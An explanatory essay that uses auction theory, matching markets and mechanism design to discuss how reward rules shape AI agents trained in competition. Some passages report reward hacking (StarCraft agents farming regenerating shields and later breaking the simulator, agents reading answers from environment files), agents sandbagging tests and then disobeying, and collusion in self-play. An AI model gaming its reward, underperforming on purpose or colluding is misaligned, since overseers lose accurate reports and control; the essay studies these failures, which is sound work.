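# Designing the rules of competition: what auctions and matching markets teach about training AI agents against each other

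## Markets and training environments as games with written rules

Mechanism design is the part of economics that starts from a desired result and works backwards to rules that will produce it. In market design, its applied side, economists write the rules for auctions, school admissions and electricity exchanges, and rewrite them when participants find ways around them. Researchers who train artificial intelligence (AI) agents in competition have a similar job. They write the rules of a simulated game, let agents learn to win it, and often find the agents winning in ways nobody intended.

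The simplest designed rule is probably the one parents use to divide a cake between two children, in which one child cuts and the other chooses. Maskin (2019), in *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation*, explains why it works. The parent wants a fair division, where each child thinks his or her own piece is at least half the cake. Cutting the cake down the middle may fail, because children see a cake differently from an adult and the parent does not know how. The parent therefore has Bob cut and Alice choose. If one piece looks bigger to Bob, he has to expect Alice to take it, so he cuts two pieces he would be equally happy to keep. Alice then takes the one she prefers. Both get at least half by their own measure, although each only wants as much cake as possible and the parent never learns what either of them likes.

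### Strategies and equilibria

A *mechanism* is a set of rules for what participants may do and what outcome follows. The *participants* are the two children here and the bidders in an auction. Their *private information* is what they know and the designer does not, such as how much a child likes icing or how much a company thinks a licence is worth. A *strategy* is a participant's plan for what to do under the rules.

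*Mechanism Design*, Maskin's Nobel lecture (2007), gives an example that helps explain two more terms. An energy authority must pick a single fuel for two consumers. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings depend on whether they think mainly of the present or of the future. If they think of the present, Alice ranks gas first, then oil, coal and nuclear, while Bob ranks nuclear first, then oil, coal and gas. The authority would like to pick oil, the second choice of both. If they think of the future, Alice's order is nuclear, gas, coal, oil and Bob's is oil, gas, coal, nuclear, and the authority would like to pick gas. Alice and Bob know which case holds, but the authority does not.

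Asking them gets nowhere. Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases, so she says "future" whatever the truth is, and Bob, who always prefers oil to gas, says "present". An authority that flips a coin when the answers conflict picks the right fuel half the time. Maskin's alternative is to have Alice choose a row and Bob a column of this grid:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
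| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In the present-minded case, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Left is his *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is at least as good as any other whatever the other participants do. Alice has no dominant strategy, because top is better for her if Bob plays left and bottom is better if he plays right. But she can work out that he will play left, so she plays top, and the outcome is oil. Top and left form an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per participant, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the future-minded case, Alice is the one with a dominant strategy, which is bottom. Bob responds with right, and the outcome is gas.

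People have to know and assume more about each other to play an equilibrium than to play a dominant strategy. Bob can choose without predicting what Alice will do, but Alice has to know Bob's preferences and trust him to act on them. Designers therefore value mechanisms in which reporting one's real preferences is a dominant strategy. Economists call these mechanisms *truthful* or *strategy-proof*.

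### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and takes an action, and a program returns the new situation and a number called the reward. The training procedure then makes actions followed by high reward more likely in similar situations and other actions less likely, and the cycle repeats. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. At first the robot might turn left or right equally often. If left turns tend to come before reward, it turns left more often over thousands of attempts. Training aims to increase the total reward over time, so the robot can also learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

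An agent's *policy* is the rule it learns for choosing an action from what it observes. The *training environment* is the simulated world in which it learns, together with the permitted actions, the observations, the opponents and the numerical reward. The designer's intentions enter the training process only through that reward.

In a competitive game, the agent also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the agent, so they improve as it does. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind for the board game Go, trained this way for 40 days. It rediscovered corner openings that human players had refined over many generations, then dropped some of them in favor of its own. David Silver, who worked on the program, describes the process in an interview that Dharna and colleagues draw on as millions of small discoveries, each building on earlier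 ones.

The method is now used well beyond board games. Developers first train language models on large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to teach them mathematics, programming and other tasks. In the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain call environments central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

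### The two side by side

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compiles a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning. Its entry for "mechanism" is the reward function plus the rules of the environment. Part by part, an auction and a training environment line up like this:

| | Auction | Training environment |
|---|---|---|
| What participants may do | Bidding rules | Action space (the moves or commands available) |
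| What they can see | Information disclosure, such as whether rivals' bids are public | Observations |
| What they gain or lose | Payments, and the goods won | Reward |
| Who takes part | Bidders | Learning agents |

Designing a training environment for a single agent is much like designing a market. The designer commits to a reward, the agent's best policy is its best response to that reward, and the designer must choose the reward so that this response is the desired behavior. The comparison is weaker with several agents, because the rules lead at best to an equilibrium, and agents that are all learning at once may not reach one.

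Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which two agents each control one number, x and y. The first agent's payoff is x times y, and the second's is the same amount with the sign reversed. The point x = y = 0 is an equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its number alone. Suppose both numbers start at 0.5 and each agent repeatedly adjusts its own in the direction that raises its payoff. The pair spirals outward, and after fifty steps of size 0.1, its distance from the equilibrium has grown from 0.707 to 0.907. The path that strategies take as participants adjust to experience is called *learning dynamics*. A designer who knows only the equilibrium of a training environment can't predict this path.

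### Where trainers and market designers differ

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a mechanism designer as someone who cannot control what participants privately know or do, but who controls two rules. The decision rule determines what can happen, and the transfer rule determines who receives or pays what. This description fits a government selling radio licences, but it understates what someone training AI agents can do.

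A government takes bidders' preferences as given. If a licence is worth $10 million to a company, the auction rules will not change that. A trainer, by contrast, writes the reward that shapes the agent. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes one reading on which an AI agent's preferences are "simply whatever has been reinforced". Even so, its model assumes that the designer does not know those preferences, because training on text followed by rounds of further training leaves tendencies that nobody specified. The designer does not know what the agent is able to do either. Passing a test shows ability, since a weak agent cannot fake a pass, but a failure is inconclusive because a capable agent can fail on purpose. An AI agent also acts, whereas a bidder only sends in a number and the auctioneer does the rest. The agent can misreport its abilities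 and then disobey the instruction it receives in return, so the rules have to deter the combination.

A trainer can also make rewards as large as necessary, because a reward is only a number in a program, whereas somebody has to fund an auctioneer's payments. Bergemann and colleagues show that, in theory, a designer with an unlimited supply of such rewards can bring about any outcome if agents hold distinct enough beliefs about one another. The designer does this partly by scoring each agent on what it reports about the others. They present this result as a benchmark, and it relies on agents having beliefs about other agents' beliefs, which present systems may not have.

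Companies can stay out of an auction, so its rules must leave them no worse off for taking part. *Markets and Coordination*, by McAfee and Wilkie, lists broad participation among the objectives of market design. An agent in training cannot opt out, so a trainer can impose penalties that no company would accept. But the trainer also loses a useful signal, since a government can tell that something is wrong with its auction rules when no companies take part.

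The difference with the widest consequences concerns what happens after the game. A government that wants an *efficient* sale, in which the licence goes to the company that values it most, does not need honest bids. Suppose two companies submit sealed bids, the winner pays its own bid, and each company's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A company that bids its full value makes no profit even if it wins, and Maskin remarks that it "might as well have stayed home". Garrido-Merchán works out that in equilibrium each company bids exactly half its value. The company with the higher value therefore still bids more, and the sale is efficient even though neither company bids its true value. (Other governments care more about revenue, which Maskin treats as a separate goal.) The revelation principle, a theorem explained in the next section, ties outcomes to honest reporting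 in theory, but a government can stop once it has the outcome it wants.

A trainer usually cannot, because the product is the policy, which is then used for other work. The trainer wants a behavior, such as honest play, and the result of the training game matters mainly as a means to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-running AI assistants, points to evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment generalizes to broader misalignment. An agent that reaches the right score through a bad habit may keep that habit in its later work.

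Finally, market designers test their rules, and McAfee and Wilkie mention laboratory and online experiments and stress tests of candidate designs, but a trainer can run the actual game with the actual participants millions of times and change a rule between runs. This also gives the agents millions of attempts at the game.

### Exploits and corrections

Repetition alone lets the cutter exploit the cake rule. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies a cutter and a chooser who divide an identical cake every day. Suppose the cake is a strip from 0 to 1. The cutter cares only about size. The chooser likes the left end best, and his midpoint, where a cut makes the two sides equal in value to him, is at 0.2. The cutter does not know his midpoint, but she can find it from his choices. She cuts at 0.5 and he takes the left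 piece, so his midpoint must lie further left. She cuts at 0.25 and he takes the left piece again. She cuts at 0.125 and he takes the right one, so his midpoint lies between 0.125 and 0.25. After ten days of halving the interval, she knows his midpoint to within a thousandth. From then on she cuts just to the right of 0.2, he takes the small left piece, and she keeps almost 80% of the cake. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026) extends the search to a cutter who may make several cuts in each cake.

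An *exploit* is a strategy that the rules permit and reward but the designer did not want. Whether the cutter's search is an exploit depends on what the parent wanted. The chooser still gets at least half by his own measure every day, so the division remains fair in Maskin's sense, but a parent who wanted the children to be equally happy would object.

A *correction* is a change to the rules, the information shown, the rewards or the penalties, made to remove an exploit. Here the parent could make the chooser say "left" or "right" before he sees the cut. If he always said "right", the cutter could cut at the far right edge and leave him nothing, so a sensible chooser randomizes, and the cutter can no longer count on profiting from the chooser's tastes. But the chooser can now secure half only on average, where before he could have it every day.

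In AI training, exploiting is usually called *reward hacking*. Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where the designer has to change the reward because it encourages the wrong behavior from cases where the reward is reasonable but the designer has to close a loophole in the environment. One research project ran into both kinds in turn. Agents learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II were rewarded for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, so the agents stopped finishing those enemies off, let the shields recover and hit them again. After the researchers patched that, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

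It is easy to leave gaps in the rules of a training environment because they are in two places, the task description and the program that runs the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants exploits in text games to see whether models use them, notes that a description tells an agent what to do without listing every permitted or forbidden action. Its prompts tell agents to follow the rules of the game but don't specify what they may do with the computer files around it. An agent that finds its answer in those files has broken no explicit instruction about them, and its reward depends on whether the program accepts the answer.

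Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the cycle of exploit, patch and new exploit has a structural cause. Good work has many aspects, and any evaluation measures only some of them. Let w be the weight the designer places on an aspect, r the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, how closely the agent's behavior follows the evaluation. A measured aspect then has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. If λ is one half and every w and r is 1, measured aspects have a weight of 1 and unmeasured ones 0.5, so the agent shifts its limited effort towards whatever the evaluation covers. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved the corresponding result for employees in 1991.

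Wang and Huang see AI as new because designers can inspect the measure. A designer can often compute the sensitivities of a reward model, the program that scores an agent's work, so they propose calculating before release which aspects an agent will neglect. Employers can rarely do that with a contract. But the calculation still needs the true weights w, including those for aspects nobody has thought to measure, and a designer probably couldn't list them all.

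## Truthful auctions and the limits of rules, 1961 to the 1980s

The first aim of mechanism design, to find rules under which honesty is each participant's best strategy, grew out of a practical question about sealed bids. In an open auction, bidders call out rising prices until only one bidder is left, so the item goes to whoever values it most, at roughly the second-highest value. But governments and companies often sell by sealed bid, and the winner pays their own bid. William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University, wanted a sealed-bid procedure with the same result as an open auction. His *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed giving the item to the highest bidder at the price of the second-highest bid.

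### The second-price auction

Suppose Anna values a painting at $10, Ben at $7 and Carla at $4. If all three bid their values, Anna wins, pays $7 and comes out $3 ahead. Whether another bid would serve her better depends only on the highest bid among her rivals:

| Highest rival bid | Anna bids $10 | Anna bids $12 | Anna bids $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | wins, gains $6 | wins, gains $6 | wins, gains $6 |
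| $7 | wins, gains $3 | wins, gains $3 | gets nothing |
| $11 | gets nothing | wins, loses $1 | gets nothing |
| $13 | gets nothing | gets nothing | gets nothing |

Anna's bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. Overbidding can therefore only make her win at a loss, when a rival has bid more than the painting is worth to her, and underbidding can only make her miss a profitable win. The same holds for the others. Ben would have to bid more than $10 to win, and would pay $10 for a painting worth $7 to him. Carla would lose $6 the same way. None of this depends on the rivals being honest or sensible, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy.

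Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, but rejected it. With the same three people, Ben could bid $11, beat Anna's honest $10 and pay Carla's $4. Bidders would again have to guess each other's plans, which the second-price rule makes unnecessary, and the painting could go to someone other than the person who values it most.

### Bidding when the winner pays her own bid

In the ordinary first-price auction, guessing is unavoidable. Suppose there are n bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose each of Anna's rivals bids a fraction k of his or her value. If Anna bids b, she beats a given rival whenever that rival's value is below b/k, which has probability b/k. (She never needs to bid more than k, the most that any rival can bid.) She has n − 1 rivals, so if her value is v, her expected profit is

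(v − b) × (b/k)ⁿ⁻¹

A higher b improves her chance of winning and shrinks what she wins. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, and therefore

b = ((n − 1)/n) × v

The fraction k no longer appears. If everyone bids (n − 1)/n of their value, nobody gains by changing their bid alone, so this is the equilibrium. Each bidder bids half their value when there are two bidders, as mentioned above, two thirds when there are three, and 90% when there are ten.

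If the values of Anna, Ben and Carla come from a range of $0 to $10, Anna now wins with a bid of $6.67 and pays that amount, slightly less than the $7 she paid before. With other values she might pay more. Vickrey showed that the average price is the same under both rules. With n bidders it is (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the range, or $5 here. A seller who charges only the second-highest bid loses nothing on average, because bidders stop bidding below their values. With three bidders, however, the variance of the price is three times as large under the second-highest-bid rule.

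The first-price auction does worse when there are known differences between bidders. In Vickrey's example, everyone knows that one bidder values the item at 0.8, while the other's value could be anything from 0 to 1. The first bidder can't always bid the same amount, because the rival would top it, so he randomizes between 0.4 and 0.64. A rival who values the item at 0.7 bids about 0.57 and sometimes wins, even though the first bidder values it more. In a second-price auction with honest bidders, the item always goes to the bidder who values it most.

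### The revelation principle

Leonid Hurwicz turned the study of particular auctions into a general theory of rules. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Maskin and Roger Myerson, traces the field to his 1960 definition of a mechanism. Participants send messages, and a fixed rule turns them into an outcome. In 1972 he called a mechanism *incentive-compatible* if reporting one's private information truthfully is a dominant strategy. Economists now also use the term when truthful reporting is only an equilibrium.

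Around the same time, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea to goods that people share. Suppose a bridge costs $10, and three villagers value it at $5, $4 and $3. Each reports a value, and the village builds the bridge if the total exceeds the cost. Each villager then pays the cost minus what the other two reported, which comes to $3, $2 and $1. A villager's report affects whether the village builds the bridge but not what that villager pays for it, so honesty is again a dominant strategy. But the payments total only $6, so someone else has to cover the remaining $4.

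Because of the *revelation principle*, a designer looking for the best rules doesn't have to search through every conceivable procedure. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism that asks participants for their private information and has an honest equilibrium with the same outcome.

The first-price auction with two bidders shows why. In equilibrium, each bids half her value. The auctioneer could instead ask for their values and bid half of each reported value on that person's behalf. If Anna, whose value is $10, reported $6, the auctioneer would bid $3 for her rather than $5. This would not help her, because she could have bid $3 in the original auction, where $5 was her equilibrium bid.

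The general proof works the same way. Let m(t) be the message that a participant with private information t sends in the original equilibrium. The new mechanism takes a report t′ and produces the outcome that m(t′) would have produced in the original mechanism. If a participant with information t gained by reporting t′, she would also have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

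Myerson used the principle in 1981 to find the auction that earns a seller the most. If values are equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100, for example, the seller should refuse bids below $50, however many bidders there are. The principle also makes it possible to prove that a goal is out of reach, since if no honest mechanism attains it, no mechanism does. (Researchers extended it to AI agents in 2026, as a later section describes.)

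The two versions of the first-price auction are equivalent for a seller. But a trainer keeps the policy, so it matters that one version rewards the agent for reporting its value and the other rewards it for bidding half that value.

### Two impossibility theorems

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the best-known limit on truthful rules. Suppose a rule involves no chance, can produce at least three outcomes, and lets participants rank those outcomes in any order. If honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed participant always gets her favorite outcome. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this as part of a result about games in general, so replacing the ballot with a cleverer procedure does not avoid the limit.

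Suppose seven people vote on options a, b and c, with ties going to the earlier letter. Three vote for a and three for b. The last voter likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes for c, a wins on the tie-break, but if she votes for b, she gets her second choice. She could never gain by voting against her favorite if there were only two options, but with three, this will sometimes happen under any rule that responds to more than one person's ranking.

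The theorem does not apply to auctions because not every ranking of outcomes is possible in them. Every bidder would rather pay less, and the standard models assume that nobody cares what a rival pays. Restricted preferences also make honesty safe for one side of the market in deferred acceptance, the matching procedure in the next section.

Money does not solve everything, however. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller who owns an object worth w to her and a buyer to whom it is worth v. Each knows only his or her own value. The values are independent and come from continuous distributions over ranges that overlap, so either could be higher. The theorem is that no mechanism can satisfy all of these conditions at once:

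- the participants' strategies form an equilibrium;
- both parties expect to do at least as well as by staying out;
- nobody outside provides a subsidy;
- the object changes hands whenever v is greater than w, and only then.

Both traders have a reason to bluff, and removing both reasons costs money. Vickrey's pricing would charge the buyer the seller's value, w, and pay the seller the buyer's value, v, so that neither could improve the price by lying. If v is 0.8 and w is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and someone else has to supply 0.5. Vickrey had found this problem in 1961 when he considered a public agency standing between buyers and sellers, and he doubted that the scheme could justify its cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the shortfall remains even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium, meaning each trader's best strategy when the other is honest.

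The theorem assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whatever happens. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, a later paper, drops this assumption and gives natural examples in which efficient trade is possible.

The loss can be calculated for a *double auction*, in which the seller names an asking price, the buyer names a bid, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is higher. When the seller's value w and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the seller mostly asks for 2w/3 + 1/4 and the buyer mostly bids 2v/3 + 1/12. If w is 0.5 and v is 0.7, the seller asks for 0.58, the buyer bids 0.55, and they miss a trade that would have benefited both. They trade only if v exceeds w by at least 0.25, which yields about 84% of the possible gains. No unsubsidized mechanism does better in this case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences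 concludes that governments selling assets cannot count on resale to correct a sale to the wrong company.

This second theorem matters less to a trainer, who has neither a budget to balance nor participants who can refuse.

### Bidders who act together

A dominant strategy protects a mechanism against manipulation by one participant, but not by several acting together. In the second-price auction for the painting, Anna can pay Ben to stay away. She then wins at Carla's $4 instead of $7, which leaves $3 for her and Ben to share. Ben has no reason to break the agreement, because Anna still bids $10 and he could only beat her at a loss. In a first-price auction, Anna would have to lower her own bid to profit from the deal, and Ben could then outbid her. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, prove a general version of this result. A cartel that cannot control its members' bids can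 still eliminate all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one.

Worse problems appear when bidders want packages of items. In the general form of Vickrey's auction, each winner pays what his or her presence costs the other bidders. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom ask why hardly anyone uses it, and give an example with two radio licences. A national company wants both or neither, and would pay $2 billion for the pair. Two regional companies want one licence each, and would pay $2 billion apiece. The regional companies win. If either had stayed away, the remaining bidders could have obtained $2 billion of value from the licences, which is what the other regional company obtains anyway. Each winner therefore costs the others nothing and pays nothing, so the government earns nothing.

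Suppose that a licence is worth only $0.5 billion to each regional company. If everyone bids honestly, the national company wins. But if both regional companies bid $2 billion, they win both licences and pay nothing, as before. Neither could profit by exaggerating alone, because it would pay $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion. They can therefore profit by lying together, even though honesty is a dominant strategy for each. A single company could get the same result by registering under two names.

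Ausubel and Milgrom trace these failures to the national company's all-or-nothing demand. If every bidder regards the licences as substitutes, losing bidders cannot profit from a joint lie and no bidder can profit from using false names, but a ring like Anna and Ben's still works.

Self-play is an awkward case for a guarantee of this kind, because a single change to the policy can change several participants at once.

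### Several equilibria

Even the second-price auction has a bad equilibrium. Suppose Ben bids $20 and the other two bid nothing. Ben gets the painting free, and Anna, who values it more, would have to pay $20 to take it from him. No bidder can gain by changing only their own bid. Bidding nothing is a poor strategy for Anna, since an honest bid could never hurt her and might help, but the definition of equilibrium does not exclude it.

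The problem is more serious where there are no dominant strategies. The double auction has infinitely many equilibria. In one, the seller always asks for 1, the buyer always bids 0, and they never trade. In 1979 the economist Robert Wilson found another kind of equilibrium in auctions of divisible goods where all winners pay the same price. Each bidder offers high prices for any amount below an expected share, which deters the others from trying to take more. Together they divide the goods at a very low price, a form of tacit collusion that the rules permit.

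Rules that have a good equilibrium are therefore weaker than rules whose equilibria are all good. Maskin's energy grid for Alice and Bob is of the stronger kind, since its only equilibrium in each case is the right one. In the 1970s he worked out when such rules exist. The condition is *monotonicity*, which means that if an outcome is right in one case, and in a second case it has not fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking, it must be right in the second case too.

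A small change to the energy example breaks this condition. Bob ranks nuclear first, then oil, coal and gas, in both cases. Alice ranks gas first, then oil, coal and nuclear in the present-minded case, and swaps coal and nuclear in the future-minded case. The authority wants oil in the first case and nuclear in the second. A mechanism that achieved this would have a pair of strategies that is an equilibrium in the first case and leads to oil. In the second case, Bob has no new reason to change his strategy, because his preferences are the same. Alice would change hers only to get gas, the one fuel she prefers to oil, but she had the same preference in the first case and would have changed then. The pair is therefore still an equilibrium, and it leads to oil when the authority wants nuclear.

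With three or more participants, monotonicity is also sufficient under the mild condition that an outcome always counts as right if all but one participant rank it first. Two participants are harder to handle because if Alice or Bob departs from the plan, the designer may not be able to tell which of them did. With a third participant, the designer can identify the one who departed.

Two training runs under the same rules may therefore reach different equilibria, one of them collusive.

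### Rules that rely on less

To use the first-price formula, bidders must know how many rivals they have and how the rivals' values are distributed, and must trust that the rivals know this too. In 1987 Wilson argued that game theory works best for analyzing trading rules that everyone really does know, and is weaker when it assumes that everyone also knows such things as one trader's guess about another's preferences. Economists took this as a call for rules that do not depend on fine details of what participants believe.

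Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris made the idea precise in 2005. They asked when a designer can reach a goal whatever participants believe about one another, including about one another's beliefs. In a broad class of settings, this is possible only if honesty is each participant's best response when the others are honest, whatever private information the others have. If each participant's value also depends only on their own information, as with Anna's painting, honesty must be a dominant strategy. Requiring robustness therefore leads back to Vickrey's kind of rule.

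Participants still have to notice that honesty is best. *Shengwu Li, Obviously* (2016), a blog post by one of the economist Shengwu Li's advisers, reports that people generally know not to overbid in an ascending auction. In a sealed second-price auction, they bid both above and below their values, even though the two auctions are strategically equivalent. Telling participants that honesty is best may not be enough to help them, and it is not always true. Google once wrongly advertised its auction for search advertisements as one in which bidding one's value was a dominant strategy.

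Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a participant could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of keeping to it. In a clock auction, the price rises, bidders drop out, and the last one left pays the price at which the clock stops. If Anna values the item at $10, her obviously dominant strategy is to stay until the price reaches $10 and then quit. At $6, quitting gets her nothing, and staying until $10 also gets her nothing at worst. At $10, quitting gets her nothing, and staying can't get her anything better. She can see that this strategy is best without considering what Ben will do.

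The sealed version fails this test. If Anna bids $12, she gains $10 in the best case, where nobody else bids, while an honest bid gets her nothing in the worst case. To see that $12 is still a mistake, she has to go through the cases one by one, as in the table above.

Laboratory experiments since 1987, including Li's, have found that people bid much closer to the dominant strategy with a clock than with sealed bids. It is less clear that obviousness is the reason. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, summarize an experiment that repeated Li's and added intermediate formats. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock. In another, they bid on the clock itself, which makes the dominant strategy obvious in Li's sense, but this change made no significant difference. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch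 attribute much of the improvement to learning, which depends on the feedback people get and, to a large extent, on how the experimenter presents it.

### The actions on the list

All of these theorems, from Vickrey's to Li's, start from a list of what participants can do. The argument for the second-price auction covers every number Anna might bid, but not the possibility that she reads Ben's bid first, or that the seller opens her envelope, sees $10 and adds a false bid of $9.99. Vickrey knew this and suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids until all of them were in. He also worried that the winner and the seller's agent might bribe the second-highest bidder to withdraw.

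Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, makes the assumption explicit. He distinguishes the legal strategies, which the designer wrote down, from the "true game", which includes everything participants are able to do. Economists sometimes call an equilibrium self-enforcing because no participant gains by deviating from it alone. Hurwicz rejects this because the definition compares a participant's strategy only with other legal strategies, and an illegal one may benefit the participant more. Enforcement succeeds only if the illegal strategies are less attractive than the legal ones. Occasionally a physical device is enough, such as the spikes in a parking lot that slash the tires of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. More often people have to monitor the participants, and those people may need monitoring too.

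In a training environment, the true game is whatever the program will execute. The StarCraft agents that broke their simulator were still playing that game, using a move the researchers had not listed.

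## The medical match and school choice, 1945 to the present

American hospitals spent decades getting around rules about how they could hire new doctors. Internships began around 1900, and there were more positions than medical graduates. A hospital could get ahead by hiring slightly earlier than its rivals, who then moved earlier too. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) describes the failed appeals for restraint. In 1926 Presbyterian Hospital in New York announced that it would wait until April of students' final year and hoped that others would follow, but it soon gave up. By 1944 hospitals were hiring students two years before the job began, when they knew little about how good the students would be.

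Economists call this *unraveling*. All the hospitals would have preferred to hire late, but each wanted to hire before the others. The medical schools stopped it in 1945 by agreeing to withhold transcripts and letters of reference until the end of the third year. The schools controlled information that hospitals needed and gained nothing from early hiring themselves, but they had to act together. Schools in New York City had tried a local embargo a year earlier and dropped it when they found that hospitals in two neighboring cities were filling all their positions before it ended.

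Hospitals then competed over how quickly students had to answer. A student with an offer from her third choice and a place on her second choice's waiting list wanted to wait, but the hospital that had made the offer wanted an immediate answer because its next candidates might soon accept other offers. Students had ten days to decide in 1945 and a week in 1946. In 1949 the medical schools proposed sending every offer by telegram at 12:01 a.m. and giving students until noon, but the hospitals rejected twelve hours as too long. The 1950 rules restored the twelve hours and banned telephone calls during that time, because hospitals had been calling to demand answers and students to ask for offers.

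The medical associations finally replaced the offers with a clearinghouse. Students would rank hospitals, hospitals would rank students, and a central office would match them. Roth's *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match* describes a flaw in the algorithm they tried in 1950. It first matched students and hospitals that had put each other first. It then matched students with their first-choice hospital if they were in its second group, and only after that matched students with their second choice if they were in its top group. The order was apparently meant to favor students. But a student who ranked a famous hospital first and failed to get in could find her second choice already filled with students it had ranked below her, even though it had put her in its top group.

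Students noticed that they could lose by taking such a "flyer". Hardy Hendren, a student at Harvard Medical School, organized a committee that proposed a different algorithm, already in use in Boston. The associations adopted it for the first real match, for internships starting in 1952, but considered the change too minor to publicize widely. More than 95% of eligible students and hospitals took part in the early years, although participation was voluntary.

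### Deferred acceptance

The students' algorithm was a form of *deferred acceptance*, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described independently in 1962. Suppose three students and three hospitals, each with one position, have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | City | Lake | Hill |
| **Eli** | City | Lake | Hill |
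| **Fay** | Lake | Hill | City |
| **City** | Fay | Dana | Eli |
| **Lake** | Dana | Eli | Fay |
| **Hill** | Eli | Fay | Dana |

In the version where students apply, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Dana and Eli apply to City, and Fay applies to Lake. City prefers Dana, so it holds her application and rejects Eli. Lake holds Fay's.
2. Eli applies to Lake, which prefers him to Fay. Lake holds his application and rejects hers.
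3. Fay applies to Hill, which has nobody. No rejected students remain, so the held applications become matches.

Eli lost nothing by trying City first, because Lake had not yet committed to Fay. The result is a *stable matching*, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. If Eli prefers City to Lake, he must have applied to City first, and City must have rejected him for someone it preferred. Hospitals only replace an application with one they like better, so City still prefers the students it accepted to Eli.

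The same steps work with the hospitals making offers. City then approaches Fay, Lake approaches Dana and Hill approaches Eli. Each student has only one offer, so all three accept. This matching is also stable, because every hospital gets its first choice, but all three students do worse than before. Gale and Shapley proved that, in general, each participant on the proposing side gets the best partner he or she could have in any stable matching, and each participant on the other side gets the worst.

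Reporting their real preferences is a dominant strategy for all students when students apply, but not when hospitals make the offers. In the second case, for example, Eli could leave Hill off his list. Hill would then turn to Fay, who would drop City for it. City would turn to Dana, who would drop Lake, and Lake would make Eli an offer, giving him his second choice instead of his third. No algorithm that always produces a stable matching can make honesty a dominant strategy for both sides.

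In the 1952 algorithm, hospitals made the offers. Students were no longer penalized for ranking a long shot first, but they could still have reason to misreport their preferences. To gain from misreporting, a student in Eli's position would need to know a lot about everyone else's preferences. If he cut his list one place too short, he could end up with no job.

### Newcastle's priorities

British hospitals had the same problem in the 1960s, when they hired medical students a year and a half before graduation. A royal commission recommended clearinghouses on the American model. But the American medical literature did not explain the algorithm in detail, so each region of the National Health Service devised its own (Roth, 2008, *What have we learned from market design?*).

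Newcastle multiplied the student's ranking of the hospital by the hospital's ranking of the student and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. A pair who ranked each other first had a product of 1. With the preferences above, Dana and City have a product of 2 (her first choice, its second). Dana and Lake also have a product of 2, but the algorithm breaks this tie in the student's favor and matches Dana with City. Fay and Lake have a product of 3, as do Eli and Hill, so both pairs match before Eli and Lake, who are each other's second choice and have a product of 4.

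The outcome is unstable, since Eli prefers Lake to Hill and Lake prefers Eli to Fay. Eli can fix it by claiming that Lake is his first choice, which lowers the product to 2. A safer plan is for Eli and Lake to agree months earlier to rank each other first, which guarantees the match. Kagel and Roth report in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* that by the time Newcastle gave up its scheme in 1981, 80% of the lists from both sides contained a single name. Participation was compulsory, but students and hospitals were using the clearinghouse to register deals they had already made.

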